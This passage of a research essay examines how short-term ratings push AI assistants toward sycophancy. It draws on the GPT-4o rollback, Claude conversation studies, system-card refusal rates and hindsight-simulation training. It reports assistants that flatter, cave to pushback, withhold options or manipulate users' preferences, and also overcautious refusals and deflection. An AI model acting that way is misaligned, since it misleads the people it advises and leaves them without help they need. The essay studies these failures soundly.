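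Patients differ in what they want to know. Van der Velden and colleagues report that the vast majority of people with metastatic cancer want to hear about the expected outcome. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* concludes that many patients and families, but not all, appreciate a clear and truthful prognosis, and that they often don't expect doctors to know exactly how long someone has left. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 61.8% of patients wanted the oncologist to find a way to maintain hope, and 16.9% put hope above the truth. Patients in that last group might never endorse hearing a survival estimate.

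Others are glad to have heard bad news. *The message hurts, but it would be worse if nothing was said* is an interview study of people with end-stage heart failure and their families. Most of the patients had long received ambiguous and varying information from different doctors. The study takes its title from one of its two main themes, and the other was that a clear message helped people handle life afterwards. This is close to hindsight endorsement, although the study could not include the views of people who had died or declined an interview.

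In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, all the residents also wanted patients to direct how such a tool is used, and some feared that knowing the estimate could harm people early in an illness. An assistant can respect this by asking how much the patient wants to know, which isn't deflection as long as it then gives the range to a patient who wants it. The patient in the running example has already asked, so checking again might only add delay.

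### How chatbots answer cancer patients

Tests of chatbots rarely distinguish careful answers from evasive ones. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis in April 2026. Five healthcare professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated 90.6% of Gemini's answers as safe, 79.2% of ChatGPT's, 77.4% of Copilot's, 69.8% of Doubao's and 62.3% of DeepSeek's. Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

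The definition of safety gives considerable weight to caution. Raters marked an answer as unsafe if it made a definite survival prediction, caused excessive fear or hopelessness, played down the need for professional care, or left out a warning that AI can't replace a clinician's advice. They also marked answers as unsafe for other reasons, such as ignoring differences between patients or recommending unproven treatments.

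Some of this is sensible, because the questions often lacked details such as the stage of the cancer, and a chatbot that told such a person they had eight months to live would be guessing. A frank answer could still be rated safe if it gave a typical range and explained what affects it. But an answer could be rated unsafe for lacking a disclaimer and not for being vague, so one that obscured the range with qualifications could also be rated safe.

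Raters might have marked down a missing figure in the separate accuracy score, but the standard for a good answer there also emphasised uncertainty and encouraged patients to have a clinician interpret their own case. The raters agreed closely on safety (a kappa of 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they applied the definition consistently, but not that patients benefited from the highest-scoring answers. If a developer used similar ratings as harm labels, training could encourage deflection even though every rater was an expert.

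Researchers have more directly tested a different failure, accepting a patient's false premise. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) began with questions from real cancer patients. Three oncologists found the models' answers generally accurate, with an average of 4.13 out of 5 for GPT-4-Turbo, but the models often overlooked false assumptions in the questions. For example, a patient whose cancer is unlikely to be cured might ask how to prepare for the years after a cure. A model could give sound advice on diet and exercise without correcting the patient's false hope.

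The researchers then built a set of 585 questions with false assumptions, and no model corrected the assumptions in more than 30% of them. The questions were adversarial, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail ordinary patients. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

Newer models seem to reject false claims more often when a user insists on them. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on ten patient records at five increasing levels of pressure. Smaller models generally failed more often as the pressure rose. Larger ones were much more resistant, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still failed occasionally. Ten records is a small sample, and refusing to endorse a false medical claim under pressure is easier than volunteering an unwelcome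 fact.

Changing an answer can also be reasonable if the patient has revealed something new. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the patient add no new symptoms. Nine models play the doctor and talk to the same simulated patient, who describes the symptoms at the start and then repeats a belief, set at one of five levels, over three further turns. A model that changes its diagnosis is therefore probably responding to the repeated belief. The same design would work for prognosis, with a patient who keeps saying that the treatment will cure them.

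### What carries over to paid raters

Paid raters who compare answers written for the algebra student or the cancer patient don't have to redo the exercise or live with the prognosis. They should therefore mind the effort or bad news less than the student or patient would, but as in the earlier model, this favours candour only if they still care enough about the later benefit.

Raters could more easily repeat the mistake about learning. Harvard students took a smooth lecture as a sign that they had learned a lot. A rater may likewise take a fluent, complete solution as a sign of good teaching, because the rater can see the explanation but not what the student can now do. Seeing both answers side by side might help a former teacher notice that one of them does all the student's work, but it could also make the bare hint look unfinished.

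The video trial suggests that people keep some of their preference for hopeful news when the news is for somebody else, since its viewers rated another person's consultation. But the viewers were patients at a supportive care centre and could easily have imagined themselves in the scene. Healthy contractors might react less strongly.

Raters also lack the feedback that seems to correct people's judgement in teaching and medicine. Students can see their results improve over a whole course, and patients can come to trust a frank oncologist over several months. A contractor who labels one exchange and moves on to the next doesn't get this feedback. Training raters with examples whose later results are known could provide some of it, though nobody in these studies tried this.

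Tutoring would be a practical place to measure the difference, because exams provide a result within weeks. Researchers could randomly assign students to a tutor that gives hints or one that gives answers, and ask them to rate each session. Paid strangers and experienced teachers would rate transcripts of the same sessions. Comparing all three sets of ratings with scores on exams taken without the tutor, and with grades in the next course, would show whether strangers undervalue hints as much as students do and whether teachers judge them more accurately. Liang and colleagues have so far used a cheaper method, a task of advising students on courses in which the later results are simulated.

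## What the records of deployed assistants show

Companies that run AI assistants collect ratings from users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. These users asked for help for themselves and feel the discomfort of a candid answer, so their ratings may be more biased against candour than those of paid raters. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI added such user ratings to the training of GPT-4o and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

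### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Urging a founder who is about to leave a salaried job to act at once could do more damage than praising them.

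OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

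An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal puts the candid answer to the founder 1 point ahead, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the candid answer's lead is

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

With a KL weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives the candid answer 98% of the time at w = 0.2, 73% at w = 0.3 and 12% at w = 0.4. Starting from w = 0.2, two changes that each raise w by 0.1 could therefore look tolerable when tested separately but together make the model flatter most founders. This resembles OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself.

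The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's checks, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

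### Why the tests didn't catch it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones, such as a founder who wants to hear that a plan is brilliant.

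The company then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But the company had trained it partly on thumbs ratings, so the test couldn't show whether good results on similar measures meant the model had become more useful or better at pleasing people.

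Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users soon complained about what VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes as "cartoonish" levels of flattery. The A/B test may not have predicted these complaints because an average can hide a minority who strongly dislike a model, or because praise that is pleasant once may become irritating when every answer contains it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second explanation. It attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting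 for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before the full rollback, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a finished model. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also decided to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional pre-release trial for users who want to give feedback.

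The change most relevant to rater myopia was the company's plan to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in how it uses feedback. This would improve on ratings given seconds after an answer, but satisfaction isn't the same as benefit. The founder might remain satisfied with a flattering assistant for months, until their savings run out, and might then stop using it without ever leaving a rating that reflects the loss.

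Continued use would be an even poorer measure of benefit. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have turned to it more often. Even so, a company that treated heavy use as a sign of benefit would have counted the heaviest users as successes.

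Some users also remained attached to GPT-4o long after the rollback. VentureBeat reported that users complained within hours of GPT-5's release in August 2025 that it seemed cold and robotic. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the model's remaining daily users, who made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people. They objected to the newer model's colder personality and to added guardrails that discouraged the relationships some of them had formed with GPT-4o.

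These complaints are about both tone and substance, so they don't show that the users wanted flattery. A warm assistant that also told them unwelcome facts might have satisfied many of them. But their loyalty is a problem for any measure of long-term satisfaction, because people could rate an assistant highly out of attachment, whether or not its advice has helped them.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

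Anthropic's records allow a rough comparison between the ratings people give before and after they learn how an assistant's advice turned out. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify whether each conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and whether it contained signs that such a distortion had occurred.

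| What could be distorted | Rating when a distortion was possible | Rating when there were signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In the conversations about actions, the signs often included regret. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had adopted a false belief typically showed no regret. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief.

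Rater myopia would produce this pattern. People approved of the advice before they experienced its bad effects and disapproved afterward. The high ratings from people with false beliefs look more like mistaken forecasts, which later ratings would correct only if those people had learned the truth by then.

Regret also appears too rarely in the records to correct the average approval rate. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found 13,172 with moderate or severe potential to distort users' actions. About 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the whole sample, showed signs that users' actions had actually been distorted. That is roughly one in fifty of the 13,172. If rated conversations had a similar mix, even a thumbs-down from all of these users would lower the group's approval rate by only about two percentage points. More people probably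 had regrets, but someone who regrets a message may have no reason to reopen the chat and report it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The comparison is between different people, not between two ratings by the same person. Users who act on advice and return to describe the result may differ from those who rate a conversation and leave. Ratings are also optional, and people may give them mainly when a conversation goes unusually well or badly.

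The low ratings are also partly a result of how the classifier identified distorted actions. It often relied on the user's regret, and a user who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high approval of conversations where a distortion was only possible is therefore more informative, because the classifier could identify them without any sign of the user's satisfaction.

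Even that result is limited, because a thumbs rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid one. Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain the high ratings, since the researchers found consistent patterns across all the subjects they examined.

A bigger difficulty is that disempowering advice isn't always comforting. In examples from the researchers' best-of-N test of a reward model, the answer classed as disempowering was sometimes just the more direct one. One parent asked whether to give in to a three-year-old who was screaming because the television was off. Both answers advised holding firm, but the one classed as disempowering gave plain instructions, while the other added that the parent knew the child best. For a parent who dreads the tantrum, firm advice to sit through it could be help that hurts at first.

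Users may approve highly of conversations that could distort their actions or value judgements partly because they like clear answers. The results on beliefs are more relevant to candour, because Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. Anthropic concludes in its summary of the research that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, since many users ask Claude to make decisions for them and accept the result with little resistance.

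Changes in usage don't settle the matter either. In months when mental health conversations made up a larger share of the rated conversations, a larger share of them also had disempowering potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that disempowering conversations attract users. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the correlation could also appear if models became more disempowering over time and users disliked this in every subject, though less in mental health.

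### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) instead started with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. After keeping only unique users, the researchers found 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

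Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each conversation for sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. These criteria come closer to measuring candour than a count of how often Claude agreed would.

The judge found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About 12% of all the conversations were about relationships, so these made up roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that a partner or relative was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped someone find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness.

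The overall figure of 9% may understate the problem, because many requests for guidance don't call for an unwelcome answer. If only 30% of the conversations had called for one, and all the sycophancy had occurred in those, Claude would have been sycophantic in 30% of them. To measure this, researchers would first have to identify the conversations in which a good adviser would have told the person something they did not want to hear.

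Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. This is consistent with experiments by Yao and colleagues in which trained models abandoned correct answers after a simple objection. The records alone can't show that pushback caused the difference, since people may object more in long or emotional conversations, which also give Claude more chances to be sycophantic.

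Pushback also explains little of the high rate for relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. If the sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it applied everywhere, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point, far less than the gap between relationships and other subjects. Something else about these conversations must matter more, and the researchers suggest that hearing only one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

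The same records also give reason to worry about excessive caution. On high-stakes questions, such as medication doses, infant care and immigration, Claude acknowledged its limits and recommended human help, which the researchers considered appropriate. But some users had told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't access or afford a professional. If a patient can't afford to see an oncologist and Claude could safely give the usual survival range, referring the patient to one instead is deflection. Anthropic planned to develop tests for such situations but did not report how often a referral had replaced a useful answer.

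### Retraining on written principles

Anthropic used these findings to change its training. The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophancy, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that included them. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded the answers on how well they followed the company's written constitution, not on whether they won the user's immediate approval.

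The researchers tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave each model the beginning of these conversations as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes a candid reply harder, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation and would have to depart from what it appeared to have told the user before.

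In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas of personal guidance, as did Claude Mythos Preview, although the new training conversations concerned only relationships. In one example, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

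The researchers say they can't attribute the improvement to the new data, because many other things change between one model and the next. The choice of test conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, they would overrepresent situations where that model was weak, and a new model could do better on them without being more candid in general. A fairer test would be to train two versions of Opus 4.7 that differ only in whether they were trained on the relationship data, and compare them on new conversations.

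Claude models also graded responses during training and judged them in the study. If these models share a blind spot, such as mistaking a polite refusal to judge for honesty, the trained model could learn to exploit it and the test wouldn't detect the problem. One published example raises this concern. A user sought praise for a piece of writing and then asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information. Declining was reasonable in that case, but the same reply would have been deflection if the user had asked whether the writing was any good.

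### Less flattery, more discouragement

A developer can check for this side effect by measuring sycophancy and excessive caution in the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model, includes both. An AI investigator ran about 2,900 test sessions, ranging from routine requests to attempted misuse, and a separate AI judge scored the model's behaviour on several dozen measures.

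Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic and refused acceptable requests about as often. But it did worse on a measure called "wet blanket", which covers an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. According to the card, this may be linked to the improvement on sycophancy. People who tried the model before its release also found it less sycophantic and cooler in tone, and some complained of preachiness and unnecessary refusals.

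The result suggests that developers can overcorrect and replace flattery with discouragement that is no more useful. But the judge may have counted some deserved criticism as excessive, since any honest assessment of the founder's plan is discouraging. An overall score for tone doesn't show whether a model has become more candid or only gloomier.

Another of the card's measures is closer to what the founder needs. It checks whether a model leaves out facts that the user would clearly find important. Sonnet 5 did better on it than Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the model became more candid as well as colder, although the average covers many kinds of task besides advice.

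Sonnet 5 also admitted ignorance more often than Sonnet 4.6. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it declined to answer 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong, while Sonnet 4.6 got 35.0% wrong. The published scores imply that the share of correct answers fell by only about two percentage points. Most of the extra caution therefore seems to have replaced errors rather than correct answers. But Anthropic had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training as unhealthy, so the changes may not reflect a deliberate balance between candour and caution.

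### Caution added after training

The card separately reports how often models refused acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. The researchers tested each model without a system prompt and again with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for the public.

| Model | Safe response to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai | Acceptable requests refused, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai |
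|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |

The system prompt made all four models safer on harmful requests and more likely to refuse acceptable ones. Sonnet 5's refusal rate more than doubled, although its training was the same in both tests. So some of the caution people see in a finished product comes from the company's instructions.

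The table also suggests that a model can be safe without refusing often. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded safely to harmful requests slightly more often than Sonnet 5 and almost never refused an acceptable one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports high rates of safe responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

These rates are low enough that outright refusal is unlikely to be the main obstacle to candid advice. Sonnet 5's additional refusals were also concentrated on questions about explosives, such as safety procedures and regulation, and not on topics like business plans or prognoses. But this test, like Nakao and Takemoto's robot test, counts only outright refusals, so it would miss deflection.

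## Evaluating and training on later outcomes

A thumbs-up at the end of a chat comes too early to show whether the advice worked. A developer could instead wait for the result, simulate it, or ask a judge to predict it. Researchers have tested versions of these ideas, mostly on tasks much simpler than telling a founder that a business plan loses money.

### Rating advice after a simulated result

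RLHS, the method of Liang and colleagues, stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Their main task is shopping. A customer wants a product such as a television and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot knows the features of the three models on offer, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers produced training data in five steps:

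1. The customer questions the chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of the three models or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates the result, for example that the new television turns out to have only 4K resolution.
4. The customer compares this shop's service with another's and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, using PPO or DPO as usual.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the simulated result, so the customer judges the service while still believing whatever the chatbot claimed.

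All the training labels came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer, simulated the results and chose between the shops, both for RLHS and for the version trained on immediate ratings. To check its choices, the researchers showed each of ten shopping scenarios to 30 people. In all ten, most people preferred the shop the model had chosen, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring about shopping, but ten scenarios are few, and none of them involved bad news about the customer's own work or health.

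Liang and colleagues scored each purchase decision by its "true utility". Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

When the researchers trained a small Llama 2 chatbot with PPO on immediate ratings, simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. When the researchers trained it on ratings given with hindsight instead, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility was 0.18.

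### What shoppers thought afterwards

The team then tested two chatbots, both Llama 3 models trained with DPO, with 200 people. Each participant shopped with one of them, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
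| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, but slightly higher for the worse one. Ratings of the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point once people knew what they had bought, while ratings of the RLHS chatbot hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the feedback records from Claude, because the same people rated the service before and after they learned the result.

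The study is better evidence that people misjudge how their choices will turn out than that they dislike unwelcome truths. The shoppers already wanted the right television, and many gave good ratings because they wrongly believed they had chosen it. They did not have to hear that an idea they loved was bad.

The scoring also penalizes false claims more than it rewards unwelcome truths. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The RLHF chatbot claimed that two did, while the RLHS chatbot said that none did. The honest answer can score at most 0 because there is nothing suitable to buy. It beats the false answer only because a bad purchase scores −1.

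People who left the shop without buying anything also learned nothing new before giving their second rating, so they couldn't see what the warning had saved them. Similarly, a founder who hears about the $30 loss and keeps the salaried job never experiences the bankruptcy that would have followed. To give the warning full credit, a simulation would have to show what happens with and without it.

Training a chatbot on hindsight about only the chosen option can teach it to withhold information. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the RLHS chatbot called the $950 model the only suitable one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the result looked fine, and the purchase still scores 770/950, or 0.81. The researchers attribute the failure to partial hindsight, in which the customer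 learns only about the chosen product. Oracle hindsight gives the customer information about every product, which is possible in a simulated shop but rarely in real life.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the RLHS chatbot's average accuracy on tests for invented facts was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the RLHF version. On a test of sycophancy, or how much answers change to suit a user's preferences, the RLHS chatbot scored 0.667, the original model 0.685 and the RLHF version 0.700 (lower is better). The difference in sycophancy is small, and a chatbot can do well on both tests without ever volunteering bad news.

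### When the simulation is wrong

The accuracy of a simulation depends on the model that runs it. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having the small Llama 2 chatbot simulate the results of its own advice. With PPO, the average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model ran the simulation and −0.71 with immediate ratings. Moderate errors therefore did little damage, but whether a television has a feature is easy to simulate because the answer is already listed in a table. The founder's future is harder to simulate because it depends on customers, competitors and the founder's own persistence.

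In the founder example, the candid answer is 3 points worse than flattery now and 6 points better later. A rater who fully trusts the simulation and gives later effects their full weight will correctly choose the candid answer as long as its simulated later advantage is more than 3 points. The simulation could understate the later benefit of candour by almost half without changing the result. A simulator trained on too many success stories could make a larger error by predicting that founders who resign usually find investors.

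Although the chatbot can't cause such errors itself, training would still favour answers the simulator overrates, and more training would not correct the mistake. The simulator also has to predict how people react to advice. If simulated founders always take criticism calmly but real ones stop reading after the first sentence, training could produce an assistant whose blunt advice works only in the simulation.

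Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulated result may not capture a long process with many stages. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and to individual users, who may value the same result differently.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

A developer can also look ahead without leaving the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to choose answers that make the next few turns go better. For each possible answer, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation. The reward is an average over these continuations:

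reward = task success − length penalty + judged interactivity

The measure of task success depends on the job; for example, it can be whether the final code works. The length penalty discourages conversations that make people read and write more than necessary. A language model rates how engaging the conversation is.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also removes common words, on a guess that the user wants this. An alternative response is to ask first which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the finished-looking program, although it was wrong. The forward-looking reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to a correct program later. Such questions are a mild form of help that is less satisfying at first but more useful later.

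The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B in simulated conversations. The last column shows the model they trained with a variant of DPO that generates new conversations during training.

| | Original | Instructed to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the article the user had in mind (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
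| Correct mathematics solutions | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity, which the reward measured directly, improved the most, while task success improved modestly. For writing documents, rewards that looked one to three turns ahead worked better than rewarding the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of these assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose as the conversation continued. People can therefore come to appreciate help that takes effort within half an hour if they see the document improving, but the founder won't see any savings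 that soon.

On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. A model that learns to burden some users for their own benefit may also burden users who don't need it.

Looking further ahead also helps only if the reward measures the right result. The algebra student wants to pass an exam, but this kind of reward would count a correct solution at the end of the conversation as a success, no matter who worked it out. If the reward also penalizes length, the assistant's surest way to a high score is to supply the solution. In the Turkish mathematics trial, a chatbot that supplied solutions harmed students' exam results.

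### Waiting for real results

Measuring real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors. For the student, an exam taken without the assistant is a good measure, and researchers in the Turkish trial used one to compare finished chatbots. For personal advice, *Position*, the 2026 paper on models optimised for well-being, proposes asking consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks later. Researchers could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the particular decision. The paper recommends using the answers to evaluate assistants first, and to train them only after researchers have validated the measures.

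Sharma and colleagues, who analysed the Claude records, recommend interviewing users, following them across several conversations, and running randomised trials. They also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, and that developers train on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Interviews could reveal regrets that users never report in a chat, but would be less useful with people who still hold a false belief that an assistant confirmed.

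Later results are also noisy, because a founder can fail after good advice or succeed by luck after hearing only praise. Suppose 40% of businesses survive after candid advice and 30% after flattery. If a developer compares one business from each group, both will survive or both will fail 54% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the business that got candid advice is the one that survives only 61% of the time.

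Such labels are still more useful than those from a myopic rater, because their errors are random and average out. If the two answers start out equally common, training on the 61% preference with a KL weight of 0.1 would raise the share of candid answers to about 99%. But this works only if the developer assigns the advice at random. Otherwise, founders with sound plans might receive more praise and also survive more often, which would make praise look beneficial.

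Collecting enough results is the harder problem. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, about the size of the effect a better professor had on calculus results at the Air Force Academy, takes about 6,300. A large company could run such a trial to find out which of two versions of an assistant was better, but it wouldn't learn which answers made the difference. The results might also arrive after the company had replaced both versions.

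*Position* describes three ways to turn long-term benefit into a training signal. The least demanding is to score individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or keeping emotional support separate from agreement. A more demanding approach is to train a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding is to collect later results and compare whole conversations, favouring those that end in less regret.

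The paper's example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. Each reply that the other person is "probably just busy" is harmless alone, but over several weeks the replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately would miss this. The paper contains no experiment, so it is unclear whether the easier-to-collect signals would predict later benefit well enough to train on.

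### Who decides what counts as benefit

A developer who trains on later results must first decide which results are good. The researchers had to do this even for the shopping task, where they scored a missing feature as −1 and treated a higher price as a smaller success. The founder may value independence more than savings, and some patients would rather keep their hope than hear a survival estimate. An assistant trained to maximise savings or accurate beliefs could impose those aims on people who don't share them.

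*Position* responds to this objection mainly by giving users choices. It proposes an optional mode for long-term well-being, with the ordinary assistant still available. Users could choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

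This suits the student, who could choose a coach for algebra and a concierge for everything else. It works less well for the founder, because someone who wants praise has little reason to choose a mode that withholds it. If only people who already welcome criticism choose the coach, it won't reach many of those who would benefit most. Making it the default would reach more of them but would also be more paternalistic. The paper concedes that defaults and labels can steer people even when participation is voluntary.

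Measuring benefit can also be intrusive. To learn whether its advice worked, a company would have to ask the founder about money and the patient about treatment and family. *Position* proposes collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. That protects privacy but makes the sample less representative, because a founder who has gone bankrupt may not want to answer questions about it.

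### Advice that changes the person

A more fundamental weakness of hindsight endorsement is that an assistant can earn it by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement does. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content. She endorses this result in hindsight, though it would have horrified her when she made the request.

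Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's preferences change during the interaction, partly in response to the assistant. In another example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, so the assistant loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and values each further exposure at 100 points. If the assistant's reward is the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive by the third step. If every exposure, including the first, is scored by his final preferences, the total is positive from the first step. The researchers write that rewarding final preferences gives an assistant "carte blanche" to influence people.

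In the founder's case too, an assistant might earn a good hindsight rating either by preventing the bankruptcy or by persuading the founder that going bankrupt is something to be proud of.

RLHS prevents this in the shopping task because the customer's requirement is fixed before the conversation. But holding people to their original preferences causes other problems, since teaching and therapy are useful largely because they change people. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot for a man who initially approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. If his first preferences remain the standard, the chatbot will encourage those ways of thinking, even though he might later have questioned them.

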